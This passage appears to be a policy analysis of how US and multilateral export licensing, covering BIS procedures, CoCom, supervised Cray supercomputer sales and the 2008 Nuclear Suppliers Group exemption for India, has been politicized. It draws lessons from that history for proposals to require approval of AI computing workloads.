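# Political use of dual-use export licensing and what it predicts for approving AI workloads

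## How export licences are decided and what AI workload approval means

An export licence is a government's permission for a specific transfer of a controlled item, often with conditions on who may use the item, for what, and in what quantity. Governments require licences for weapons and for dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, such as an AI chip or a machine tool precise enough to cut missile parts. The U.S. Code (2018) also counts civilian items with terrorist, weapons-of-mass-destruction or law-enforcement applications as dual-use. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the Commerce Department issues dual-use licences. It gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and applies them through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under these rules, showing controlled technology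 or source code to a foreign engineer in California counts as a "deemed export" to that engineer's country.

Officials who grant export licences weigh commerce as well as danger. Fergusson and Kerr (2021), in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, write that Congress and the executive branch have been occupied for decades with how to balance national security and export competitiveness. Some AI-governance proposals call for large AI computing jobs to be approved before they run, and any body that did this would have to strike the same balance. Export licensing has a long record and involves a similar task, because officials decide in advance whether a particular user may have a powerful civilian technology for a particular purpose. If they have often decided on grounds other than danger, that is a reason to expect the same from people who approve AI jobs.

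### The aims that Congress set

ECRA's statement of policy, section 4811 of the U.S. Code, allows controls on items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security. It also allows them where necessary "to further significantly the foreign policy of the United States". It lists further purposes, including stopping the spread of weapons, preserving US military superiority, strengthening the defence industrial base, protecting human rights and promoting democracy. Officials must consider the effect on the US economy before imposing controls, and the system must be "transparent, predictable, and timely".

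Officials can refuse an export licence for foreign policy reasons without abusing their power. An official who refuses to license surveillance equipment for a police force because of its human-rights record acts within the law, even if the equipment poses no danger to the United States. Some economic motives are also lawful, so a refusal that looks protectionist may have a basis in statute. The U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* requires officials to deny a licence for an export that would significantly harm the defence industrial base, and it counts job losses among workers whose skills are needed for military production as one such harm.

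The policy statement ends by limiting officials to using the power only to further *all* the objectives listed above. Taken literally, hardly any single decision could meet that standard, because the objectives conflict. A refusal that protects military superiority may cost US firms foreign sales that officials are also supposed to protect under another paragraph. In practice, somebody has to choose among the objectives, and the procedure determines who makes that choice.

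### One application, step by step

Suppose a US company needs a licence to sell 2,000 AI chips to a data-centre operator abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, part 750 of the EAR, sets out the steps. They follow the Federal Register's *Administration of Export Controls* (1995), an executive order that President Clinton signed in December 1995. Congress endorsed the order's procedure in ECRA, but only as a non-binding "sense of Congress".

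The company describes the chips, the buyer and the intended use, and attaches its supporting documents. It pays nothing, since ECRA forbids licence fees. The review period starts when BIS registers the application in its electronic system. Within nine days BIS checks that the company has classified the chips correctly and asks for anything missing. It can then approve the application, announce that it intends to refuse it, send it back because no licence is needed, or refer it to other departments.

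The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application, although each can waive its right to review whole categories. Defense deals mainly with items controlled for national security and regional stability, Energy with nuclear items, and State with items controlled on most grounds, including human rights, which the regulation calls "crime control". A department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. If it recommends denial, it must give reasons and cite both the statute and the regulation. If it misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection.

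When the departments disagree, the application climbs a ladder of committees:

| Stage | Who decides | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First processing | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Departmental review | Defense, State and Energy recommend | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | The chair alone | 14 | 53 |
| Time to appeal | A dissenting department | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 | 69 |
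| Time to appeal | The head of a dissenting department | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote of department heads | 11 | 85 |
| Time to appeal | The head of a dissenting department, to the President | 5 | 90 |

The stages total 90 days, which is the order's deadline for BIS to resolve an application or send it to the President. Commerce has an advantage at every stage. The Commerce Secretary appoints the chair of the Operating Committee, an assistant secretary of Commerce chairs the next committee, and the Secretary chairs the Review Board. A department that loses at the first step needs a Senate-confirmed official to sign its appeal, and at the next step the head of the department must sign. A Defense Department analyst with a sound objection to the 2,000 chips therefore can't take it further unless a senior official thinks the case is worth a dispute with another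 department. The Board must weigh foreign policy and the domestic economy alongside national security and the spread of weapons, so political considerations are a deliberate part of its decisions.

A decision can take longer than 90 days because the limit excludes time the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) spends waiting for the applicant's answers, checking the buyer's identity and reliability through government channels, seeking another government's assurance about the end use, or consulting foreign partners where an agreement requires it. The first committee's 14-day limit is also flexible. BIS's own account, *Operating Committee (OC)*, says the committee will decide within that time "on average".

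BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023, approving 85% of them and taking 38 days on average, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg report from 2026. These figures suggest that most applications are not escalated far. Chip companies told their trade association that licences for sales to allies such as Canada and Japan took 76 days on average in the first half of 2025. The two averages do not cover the same goods, so the apparent doubling is only a rough guide to how much processing slowed.

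Bloomberg also reported, citing several people familiar with the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who oversees BIS, had insisted since 2025 on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demanded the final word. Another person familiar with the bureau called the account of Lutnick's involvement false and denied that tighter control had caused a backlog. All of them spoke anonymously. Under the regulations, the under secretary decides appeals and has no defined role in ordinary applications, though the regulations do not forbid one. The 1995 order leaves final decisions with the Commerce Secretary, who may delegate them.

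If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) means to refuse the 2,000 chips, it sends an intent-to-deny letter within five days of deciding. The letter cites the legal basis, gives reasons as specific as national security and foreign policy permit, and lists any changes that would make BIS reconsider. The company has 20 days to reply. Unless BIS announces a change of mind by the 45th day, the refusal becomes final, and the company has another 45 days to appeal. The appeal goes to the under secretary, according to BIS's *Appeals and Judicial Review*. If Bloomberg's sources are right about the vetoes, a company could be appealing to the same official who blocked its licence.

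A BIS licence covers only the chips, uses and parties in the application. It caps quantity and value and normally lasts four years. BIS can attach conditions, such as a duty to report, and the exporter is responsible for meeting most of them. BIS can also revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice, and can order the return of goods already at sea.

### Review policies, the Entity List and is-informed letters

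Much of the outcome depends on the review policy that BIS sets for each kind of export before anyone applies. Under case-by-case review there is no presumption either way. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant shows why it should not. For some exports the law removes the choice. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* and the sections that follow it require the Secretary to refuse a licence for any activity that would contribute materially to nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons. A change in review policy can matter more than hundreds of individual decisions. Switching from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review can turn a near-certain refusal into a likely sale for the same chip and buyer.

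Officials can also target a particular buyer. The Entity List names foreign companies, research institutes, government bodies and individuals to whom specified exports need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first published it in February 1997, according to an archived explanation from the bureau. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity List* (2014) gives each entry its own licence requirement and review policy, so two companies on the list can face quite different treatment. Since a rule in the Federal Register (2008), BIS has needed "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a party is involved, or may become involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests before adding it to the list.

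That test is broad. In ECRA, Congress tied the list to a narrower set of dangers, including weapons, terrorism, threatening military programmes and attacks on critical infrastructure, but it also let the Secretary take any other action necessary to carry out the law. A committee of the member agencies votes on requests from listed parties to change or remove their entries. An agency that disagrees with the result can escalate it through the same steps as a disputed licence. The listed company cannot use the ordinary appeal process, because the decision is final under the regulation as CustomsMobile reproduces it.

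The fastest way to impose a licence requirement is the is-informed letter, in which BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence for a named kind of export or for exports to a named customer. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public rulemaking. ECRA lets the Secretary give such notice individually. A rule in the Federal Register (2008) stops a company that receives notice under the EAR's end-use and end-user controls from completing even a shipment already in transit. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says that Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment who sell to China, keeps them private, and often follows them with public rules. The letters let officials act quickly when a dangerous shipment is about to leave, but they also let officials impose a control,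 and later drop it, with only one company knowing exactly what it was.

### Secrecy and the courts

Outsiders usually cannot find out why BIS approved one sale and refused another. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section keeps applications, licences and decisions confidential unless the Commerce Secretary finds that release is in the national interest. The chair or senior minority member of a responsible congressional committee can demand the documents, but confidential material can be published only if the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest.

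Congress has slightly loosened the secrecy around export licensing. The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), which became law in August 2025, requires a yearly report to two committees on applications to supply certain listed parties in Country Group D:5. This group covers the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The report must give the applicant, the buyer, the item, its estimated value and the decision. The public may see only aggregate statistics.

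Because of secrecy, outsiders learn about the political use of licensing mostly from officials' public remarks, company statements, leaks and congressional inquiries. A licence that BIS refused on good intelligence leaves no public trace, while one that a president mentions at a press conference becomes widely known. The known cases are therefore a poor sample for estimating how often politics decides a licence, but they are better evidence that it can and of how it happens.

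Courts provide little check on licensing decisions. Congress exempted most of ECRA's functions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which people challenge federal agencies. The exemption in the U.S. Code covers that Act's rules on public notice and comment and its chapter on judicial review, with narrow exceptions. An exporter therefore loses the standard claim that an agency acted arbitrarily. The 1995 order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company cannot sue under it if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) skips a referral or runs past day 90. BIS's *Appeal from an administrative action* does not let companies use the administrative appeal to challenge the issue or amendment of a regulation.

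Some lawsuits are still possible. The exemption does not mention constitutional claims, and BIS keeps a rule for protecting national security information when its actions come before a court, which suggests that some challenges can be heard. Still, an exporter who suspects a political motive has few ways to force the government to show its reasons.

### What approving an AI workload means

An AI workload is a computing job that trains, tests or runs an AI model. Workload approval means a reviewing body must permit such a job before it runs on monitored or pooled computers. For example, a company that wants to train a new model on 20,000 chips for two months would first tell the reviewing body who will run the job, how much computing it needs, what kind of model it will produce and what safeguards are in place. The body could permit the run, permit it with conditions such as a safety test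 halfway through, or refuse it. The data centre would not start the job without permission. Proposals differ on who would sit on such a body and how much it would see.

Like an export licence, workload approval would involve permission in advance, conditions, and a judgement about what the user will do. But a chip licence settles who gets the machine, and after delivery the seller's government has limited control over what the buyer does with it. Under workload approval, the user would need permission for every new covered job. This would give a reviewer with a political aim many more chances to pursue it, and a delay of weeks could do as much harm as a refusal.

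### Telling politics from risk

Politicization means a security review whose outcome follows aims other than the risk of the item, its user and its use. Four signs point to it:

1. Officials trade the decision for an unrelated concession.
2. They reverse it without new evidence of risk.
3. They take it outside the normal procedure.
4. They tie it to a payment.

None of these signs proves that a licensing decision was political. Some bargains reduce risk, and the licensing rules provide for them. For example, BIS can ask a foreign government to guarantee the end use of the 2,000 chips before it approves the sale. A promise to buy soybeans doesn't reduce risk, because it doesn't change what the buyer can do with the chips. Payment is also a strong sign, because a chip is just as dangerous after the seller pays the Treasury.

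Secrecy makes reversals harder to interpret. Officials may have evidence they cannot publish, so their silence about new evidence only weakly suggests a political motive unless something else also suggests one, such as an official openly giving another reason. The President is the final step in resolving disputes over a licence, so a presidential decision on a disputed licence is normal procedure. It becomes a warning sign when the departments never reviewed the case, or when the President announces the result before they have finished.

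These signs can have other explanations, and each case has to be checked against all of them. One is new evidence about the buyer, such as an inspection that finds chips missing from the data centre named in the licence. Another is a change in technology, since an item that was rare five years ago may now be sold by several foreign suppliers. Congress told officials to take account of this, reasoning that unilateral controls work less well on widely available goods.

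The third rival explanation, a foreign-policy ground that the law allows, is the hardest to apply because almost any bargain between governments is foreign policy of some kind. If that were enough, no decision could count as politicized. A workable rule is to accept the explanation only where officials gave the ground at the time and it concerns the buyer, the destination or the use. The explanation would then cover refusing chips to a ministry because it spies on dissidents. It would not cover releasing them because that ministry's government cut a tariff, so the release could count as politicized even though it may well be legal, given how broadly Congress wrote the foreign-policy aim.

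## Cold War controls and supercomputers sold under supervised use, 1949–1999

Western governments began coordinating their export licences at the start of the Cold War, through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The political scientist Mastanduno dates its creation to 1949 and the start of its work to January 1950. Its members were Japan, the NATO countries except Iceland and, from April 1989, Australia. They wanted to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc and other communist countries. CoCom closed in 1994, and a looser body, the Wassenaar Arrangement, later replaced it.

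CoCom's members reviewed one another's sales, much as an international body that approved AI workloads would review its members' computing. In the 1980s the United States also began selling supercomputers on condition that someone supervised what the buyer ran on them, and those sales are the closest precedent for workload approval.

### CoCom's lists and the national veto

CoCom had no founding treaty, and the Jamestown Foundation calls it a gentlemen's understanding in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*. Members agreed on common lists of arms, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods, and each government applied the lists through its own licensing office. If a French firm wanted to sell a listed machine tool to Moscow, the French government had to ask the other members for an exception. All had to agree, so one objection could stop the sale, and the United States objected more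 often than any other member. But CIA analysts noted that CoCom's decisions were not binding, so a government could in principle allow a sale despite an objection.

The same analysts described a gradual loosening of the controls up to 1979. The Soviet Union had learned to make more of the listed goods, suppliers outside CoCom had begun to sell others, and member governments wanted the trade that détente offered. Only the first two causes bear on risk, but all three favored looser controls, so it is hard to say how much the desire for trade alone changed the lists.

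In July 1984 the members tightened the rules for large computers and extended controls to software for the first time, but freed many desktop machines from control. Getler reported in *Allies Agree to Restrict Computer Sales to East Bloc* (1984) that the desktop question had caused a long political and bureaucratic fight in Washington.

Allied governments suspected that Washington used its position to help American firms, according to the encyclopedia article *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls*. They argued that because the United States claimed the right to license re-exports of American goods from other countries, it could hold up a French sale while American companies sold through their European subsidiaries. They also pointed to President Carter, who refused the American company Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to the Soviet Union and then reversed himself.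 They thought he might have wanted the business after other committee members had held back from similar deals.

A reversal like Carter's is one sign of politicization, but the allies were guessing about the commercial motive. Their complaint about re-exports has better support. A delegation for *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a US National Academies study, visited European governments and found strong objections to the American re-export rules. Nearly all the Europeans it met thought their own controls were adequate and saw the American ones as an intrusion on their sovereignty. US law required the President to certify CoCom countries whose controls met set standards, and most trade with certified countries would then need no licence. According to the National Academies, no president had certified any country by 1991.

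### What the controls cost, and a sale that got through

In *Balancing the National Interest* (1987), an earlier National Academies panel estimated that the controls eliminated 188,000 American jobs and cost the country about $9 billion a year, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. The panel also concluded that the controls had not significantly improved national security and were damaging relations with allies, and it recommended ending the Defense Department's "de facto veto" over technology sales. Lew Allen, a former Air Force chief of staff, led the panel, and Melvin Laird, a former Defense Secretary, was a member, so it was not an industry lobby.

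According to the National Academies, the panel reasoned that lost sales could also hurt the armed forces, because firms that earn less may invest less in new technology. Stephen Bryen, the Pentagon official in charge of trade security, rejected the panel's arguments. The Los Angeles Times, in *High-Tech Curbs Backed* (1987), quoted him as warning that weaker controls would give the Soviets direct access to American technology.

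A high cost is weak evidence of motive. If Washington was using CoCom to win business for American firms, the panel's figures suggest it was doing badly overall, though some companies could still have gained from individual decisions.

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules supports Bryen's side. Between 1982 and 1984, according to Wikipedia, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with eight computer-controlled machines for milling ship propellers. American officials held that the machines helped Soviet submarines avoid detection. Two allied licensing systems had failed to stop the sale, so American distrust of allied controls wasn't only a cover for commercial interests. In January 1988 CoCom's 16 members agreed to enforce the rules more tightly and to shorten the list of controlled goods, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Allies to Tighten Export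 Controls*.

### Controlling who could run a program

Supercomputers raised a problem that machine tools did not, because a foreign scientist could benefit from one without owning it, just by running a program on it. The State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of declassified papers from an interagency group on technology transfer, shows officials working through this problem.

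In March 1984 the group decided to seek an agreement with Japan, the only other country that made supercomputers. Japan agreed that both governments would make every foreign sale conditional on denying access to nationals of countries under CoCom's embargo. By August 1985 Japan had also refused about three dozen visa applications on these grounds. The United States had no matching rule at home, where 65 of the 109 American-made supercomputers outside the Defense Department were located. Scientists from embargoed countries had used American machines for hundreds of hours.

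State Department officials set out three options for privately owned machines. The government could bar these scientists altogether, bar them with exceptions that it approved case by case, or let them submit programs for the computer centre to screen. Screening would have let harmless research continue and shown the centres what people were running. But the officials expected it to require a very complicated bureaucracy, burden reluctant centre managers, and leave more room for misuse than a ban. They also thought monitoring would deter most military work, since a weapons designer would not want to reveal his program.

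The Energy Department and the White House science office objected that nobody had briefed them on the threat and that the facts behind the restriction were not well developed. Officials put off a decision on private machines until they had consulted universities. The first serious American discussion of job screening ended with officials leaning towards a ban on certain nationalities, largely because a ban was easier to run than screening.

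### The Cray for India's weather centre

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. In December 1986, the Christian Science Monitor article *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported that such a machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, compared with more than 150 hours on less powerful computers. It could also help design nuclear weapons and break codes. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and it bought most of its arms from the Soviet Union.

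The State Department supported the sale to improve relations with India. Pentagon officials feared that the technology would reach Moscow, but Indians told the newspaper that some of those officials opposed closer ties. Politics may therefore have influenced both sides of the dispute. The CIA (1986) also predicted that Indian leaders would judge Washington's commitment by its willingness to transfer high technology.

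After a year of deadlock, negotiators reached a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986. The details were secret, but the Christian Science Monitor reported a widespread belief that Washington had dropped its demands for American operators and surprise inspections, which India had rejected as infringements of its sovereignty. India had also shown interest in a Japanese machine. In November, the United States and Japan had agreed on rules for competing for the sale, but Washington soon complained that Japan was breaking them.

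In March 1987, President Reagan wrote to Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi that the safeguards were satisfactory. In the same letter, he offered an early satellite launch and American technology for India's Light Combat Aircraft, and asked Gandhi to press the Soviet Union over Afghanistan (National Security Archive, 1987). Gandhi replied in October that the computer and the aircraft had acquired a "special symbolic status" (National Security Archive). He credited the licence to Reagan's personal interest and hoped for a quick upgrade.

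India had asked for the two-processor Cray XMP-24 but got the single-processor XMP-14. The two governments signed the agreements days before Gandhi's visit to Washington that month. The Los Angeles Times, in *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*, put the price at $20 million. According to the history published by the weather centre, NCMRWF, the XMP-14 was chosen in 1988 and dedicated on 25 March 1989.

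The signature was plainly timed for diplomatic reasons, but Reagan's letter contains no explicit trade of the computer for help on Afghanistan. Some changes to the terms were also relevant to risk, since India accepted a weaker machine and agreed to limits on its use. The reported retreat on inspections is more troubling because it would have weakened the safeguards to get an agreement. Because the text was secret, outsiders could not judge how much protection the United States gave up.

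### How the supervision worked

India said it would use the computer for monsoon and other agricultural research. In May 1992 the Times of India reported that the weather centre had turned away scientists who wanted to run "urgent calculations" for a light combat aircraft and for surface-to-surface missiles. Auerbach's 1993 Washington Post article, reprinted as *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021), cites this report. Reagan had offered American technology for the aircraft, but its engineers still couldn't use the American computer. The supervisors seem to have enforced the approved use without considering whether Washington favoured the project.

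Cray officials, who had a commercial interest in selling the machines, cited the episode as proof that safeguards worked. It shows that supervisors refused people who asked openly, but not whether anyone disguised a weapons calculation as a weather model. Martin and Raghuram (1996) wrote in *Fray over Cray* that the computer stayed under direct US security until 1994. That is compatible with the earlier report that Americans would not operate it, since they could guard the machine without running it.

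The general rules became more public in June 1991. In *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls*, presidential spokesman Fitzwater (1991) announced that the United States and Japan would require strict safeguards for sales to countries of concern, such as those outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two governments would consult each other before each such export and might refuse some applications, depending on the destination and circumstances. The safeguards included constant monitoring, inspection of programs, audits, and limits on users and types of program, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Supercomputer Export Curbs Planned*.

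A later standard version survives in full in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, which dates from after April 2006. The buyer signed the plan as a condition of the licence and accepted these duties:

- **Uses:** The buyer would run only activities that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved. It would do no work on nuclear explosives, on missiles or drones for delivering weapons of mass destruction, or on plants for chemical or biological weapons.
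- **Users:** Security staff would decide who was acceptable, set up accounts and deny passwords to anyone who broke the conditions. Nationals of six countries, including Iran and North Korea, needed prior US permission.
- **Programs:** Staff would inspect programs as necessary and remove any that did not conform to the licence.
- **Logs:** The buyer would monitor security around the clock and keep at least two years of usage records for BIS to review.
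- **Remote access:** Nobody could create, load or run a program from elsewhere unless BIS allowed it. Entering transactions into an approved program, as a bank does, did not count.
- **Inspections:** The buyer would admit US officials on short notice to analyse programs, check logs and verify users.

The buyer also needed permission to resell the computer or make it faster. BIS expected that most commercial buyers would only have to certify their use, but other agencies could add conditions for riskier buyers. The current regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, still require a safeguard plan.

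These plans come close to workload approval, except that the US government approved a class of uses when it granted the licence, and the buyer's own staff then judged individual programs. American officials could check the logs afterwards but did not have to approve each job before it ran. This spared Washington thousands of small decisions and gave it fewer chances to use a single job as leverage. It also meant relying on people whose employer, and perhaps whose government, might want the forbidden work done.

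### The second Cray and other buyers

The Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore ordered another Cray, worth $10 million, and Cray built it around 1990. American agencies then argued for two years over how to stop the institute from using it for nuclear weapons and missiles. India gave up in December 1992. Auerbach reported that by then the computer was out of date and Cray was using it to test spare parts.

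India had meanwhile spent about the same sum on developing its own supercomputer, the Param, by linking as many as 256 small, readily available computers. According to Auerbach, the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, though far weaker than Cray's best. Its makers sold it abroad, including to two Russian institutes, and no American safeguard applied to it. Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, which opposed such exports, saw India's effort as proof that the policy had made a Cray hard to get. The delay may have both slowed India and kept the United States from seeing what India was computing.

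China fared better when it sought a Cray supercomputer for its weather service. The State and Commerce Departments supported the sale and Defense opposed it. A supporter of the sale told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that Defense opposed every supercomputer export. President George H. W. Bush approved the sale five days before leaving office in January 1993. Time's *A Chinese Puzzle for Clinton* reported that he overrode the Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the intelligence community and the arms control agency, and it linked his decision to his policy of normal relations with China.

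Bush overruled almost every agency responsible for judging the danger, which is stronger evidence of politics than a comparison with the Bangalore case. India had lost its computer only weeks earlier, but a weather service is easier to supervise than a research institute with many kinds of user, and the United States had sold India a weather computer too. If Time was right about Bush's reason, it had little to do with what the Chinese would run.

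In 1994 the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the arms control agency voted against selling a Cray to Israeli universities, while Commerce and State voted for it. Energy switched sides at the next committee, reasoning that bomb designers would be less likely to be caught if they used smaller in-house machines. One opponent said "safeguards are impossible with such wide access", according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*. In October 1995 experts from five agencies voted against the sale of another Cray because it was going to a secret Israeli military site. US officials later approved the sale, according to the Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*.

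The United States refused to license supercomputers for Russian nuclear weapons laboratories. The American manufacturer Convex offered to adopt a security plan and do "anything necessary" to protect national security, but Defense, Energy, State and the arms control agency all voted against its sale, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs*. The United States had good reason to fear a Russian weapons laboratory more than an Israeli intelligence service. But it is hard to explain the Israeli approval by better supervision, because inspectors would find it hardest to check anything at a secret site. The approval relied on trust in the buyer instead of knowledge of what the computer would run. These cases come from an opponent of the sales, who had little reason to publicise licences that went smoothly.

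### Why the thresholds rose

Officials used a computer's speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to decide whether it needed a licence. The levels below marked different things, but they show how quickly ordinary computers caught up.

| Date | MTOPS | What the level marked |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | A "supercomputer" under the US-Japan arrangement |
| Before the 1995 revision | 500 | Licence needed for India, Israel and Pakistan |
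| Before the 1995 revision | 1,000 | Licence needed for China and Russia |
| 1995 | 7,000–10,000 | The Pentagon's proposed new level |
| 2004 | 6,000–12,000 | Most new desktop computers |

The Wisconsin Project's *Fire Sale* gives the figures for 1995, and *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) gives those for 2004. A new desktop in 2004 had at least 30 times the speed that defined a supercomputer in 1991. No licensing office could have supervised every such machine, and today's thresholds for AI chips face the same problem.

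Manufacturers pressed hard for higher limits, arguing that foreign competitors would make any sale Washington refused, and President Clinton had promised to increase exports of advanced goods. In 1995 the Pentagon itself urged a sharp reduction in controls, which set off a dispute with other agencies, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Pentagon Urges Reduction in Controls on Supercomputers*. Washington had persuaded Japan to tighten its rules eleven years earlier, but the State Department now proposed ending the agreement with Japan unless it loosened them too, according to the group's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers*.

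Faster computers soon reached the institute that had lost the second Cray. IBM installed a machine there in 1994 that ran at 1.4 billion operations per second, and upgrades had raised it to 5.8 billion by June 1997. The Wisconsin Project's *Made in America?* reported that Commerce had licensed the original installation, although the institute was notorious as a missile site. The institute's record had not improved, so any lower estimate of the danger must have rested on fast computers being more widely available.

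The wide availability of computers was a serious argument for revising the limits. When the Clinton administration revised them again, its statement, kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security, pointed to servers and workstations that manufacturers sold by the million. The administration aimed only for a policy that would stay effective for at least six months. A computer's speed was also just a rough measure of the danger it posed. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules, and that simulating a nuclear explosion depends on closely guarded data from real tests.

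GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the government relaxed the rules on supercomputer exports in 1996 before it had identified how countries such as India and Pakistan could use the computers for military purposes. The Energy Department finished its study of nuclear uses only in June 1998, and the Defense Department's study was still incomplete that September. By then, Congress had added requirements to notify the government of exports and to check computers after delivery.

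The spread of fast computers made higher thresholds unavoidable during the 1990s, and it explains why they rose better than lobbying does. But it doesn't explain why officials made the large increase of 1996 before anyone had assessed the risk, for which commercial pressure is the more likely reason.

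## The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement, 1974–2026

Four international groups now draw up lists of goods for which their members agree to require export licences. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) covers nuclear goods, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and most dual-use items outside the nuclear field. The other two deal with missiles and with chemical and biological weapons. In CoCom, the Cold War committee, one member's objection could hold up another member's sale. In the newer groups, members agree the rules together, and each government then decides its own licences. An international scheme for approving AI workloads could easily end up with the same split between shared rules and national decisions.

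### The nuclear suppliers and the 1992 rule

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. Its plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water, both sold for peaceful use. India called the device peaceful, but the nuclear policy analyst Hibbs recounts in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (2024) that the State Department had taken the view four years earlier that developing such a device amounted to developing a weapon. In response to the test, seven countries with nuclear technology, including the Soviet Union, formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 1975. The NSG says it now has 48 member governments and describes its work as an effort to "balance trade and security interests" (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026).

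The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps two sets of guidelines. One covers items made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors and their fuel. These items are on a "trigger list", so called because exporting them triggers a demand for inspections. The other covers dual-use items that could help a nuclear weapons programme. Members adopt the guidelines by consensus, so one objection is enough to stop a change. The guidelines are voluntary, and each government applies them through its own licensing law. The group stresses that it "does not take decisions on licence applications as a group" in its description of itself, *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the United States of America* (2012), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants.

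The group was inactive from 1978 until 1991. It revived after the discovery of a secret Iraqi weapons programme, which had relied largely on buying dual-use goods that the guidelines did not cover and using them to build items on the trigger list. At Warsaw in 1992, members agreed to control about 65 dual-use items, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992). They also agreed to tell one another when they refused a dual-use sale. A government that receives such a notice should not approve the same sale without first consulting the government that refused it.

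The bigger change at Warsaw concerned safeguards, the inspections and accounting checks the IAEA uses to confirm that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Until then, a supplier could sell India a reactor if India let inspectors into that one reactor. The members now agreed to sell trigger-list items to a "non-nuclear-weapon state" only if it accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. India has nuclear weapons but counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises only countries that tested a device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. To buy a reactor, India would have had to open its weapons plants to inspectors.

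The IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992) set out two exceptions to the rule. It allowed sales that were essential for the safe operation of an existing plant, and it exempted "existing agreements and contracts". Governments later used both exceptions. Russia sold fuel for an Indian power plant and told members who objected that withholding it would be unsafe.

The rule was at least aimed at risk. It applied one test to every buyer outside the five recognised nuclear powers, based on what the buyer might do with the goods. Hibbs quotes the group's statement that almost all its members' refusals have concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes. The group has an interest in saying so, and the decisions are confidential, but the claim fits the rule and Hibbs reports nothing that contradicts it.

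### The exemption for India

The United States had pressed the group to adopt the 1992 rule, but in 2008 it asked the group to exempt India from it. According to Hibbs, George W. Bush's cabinet picks were preparing to start civil nuclear cooperation with India before he took office in January 2001. Washington saw India's democratic aspirations and growing power as a counterweight to China.

Most of the steps that supporters later cited as proof of India's good conduct came after Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced their nuclear plans in 2005, so those steps can't have been the reason for the American policy.

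A two-day NSG meeting on an exemption for India ended without agreement on 22 August 2008, according to RIA Novosti's *Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses to approve uranium sales to India* (2008). Fandom's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a volunteer-written encyclopedia article, lists Austria, Switzerland, Norway, Ireland and New Zealand among the countries with reservations. The Netherlands is usually counted as the sixth objector. The objectors wanted an end to trade if India tested another nuclear device, a ban on sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology (which can produce material for bombs), and regular reviews of India's conduct.

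The members met again on 4 September. The next day India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, restated the country's commitment to disarmament (*Statement by External Affairs Minister of India on the Civil Nuclear Initiative*, 2008). On 6 September the group adopted a statement based on an American draft, and its *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records that it did so by consensus. Hibbs writes that the United States had to put direct pressure on some members. WILPF, a women's peace organisation that opposed the deal, called it "strong-arm pressure" on six governments.

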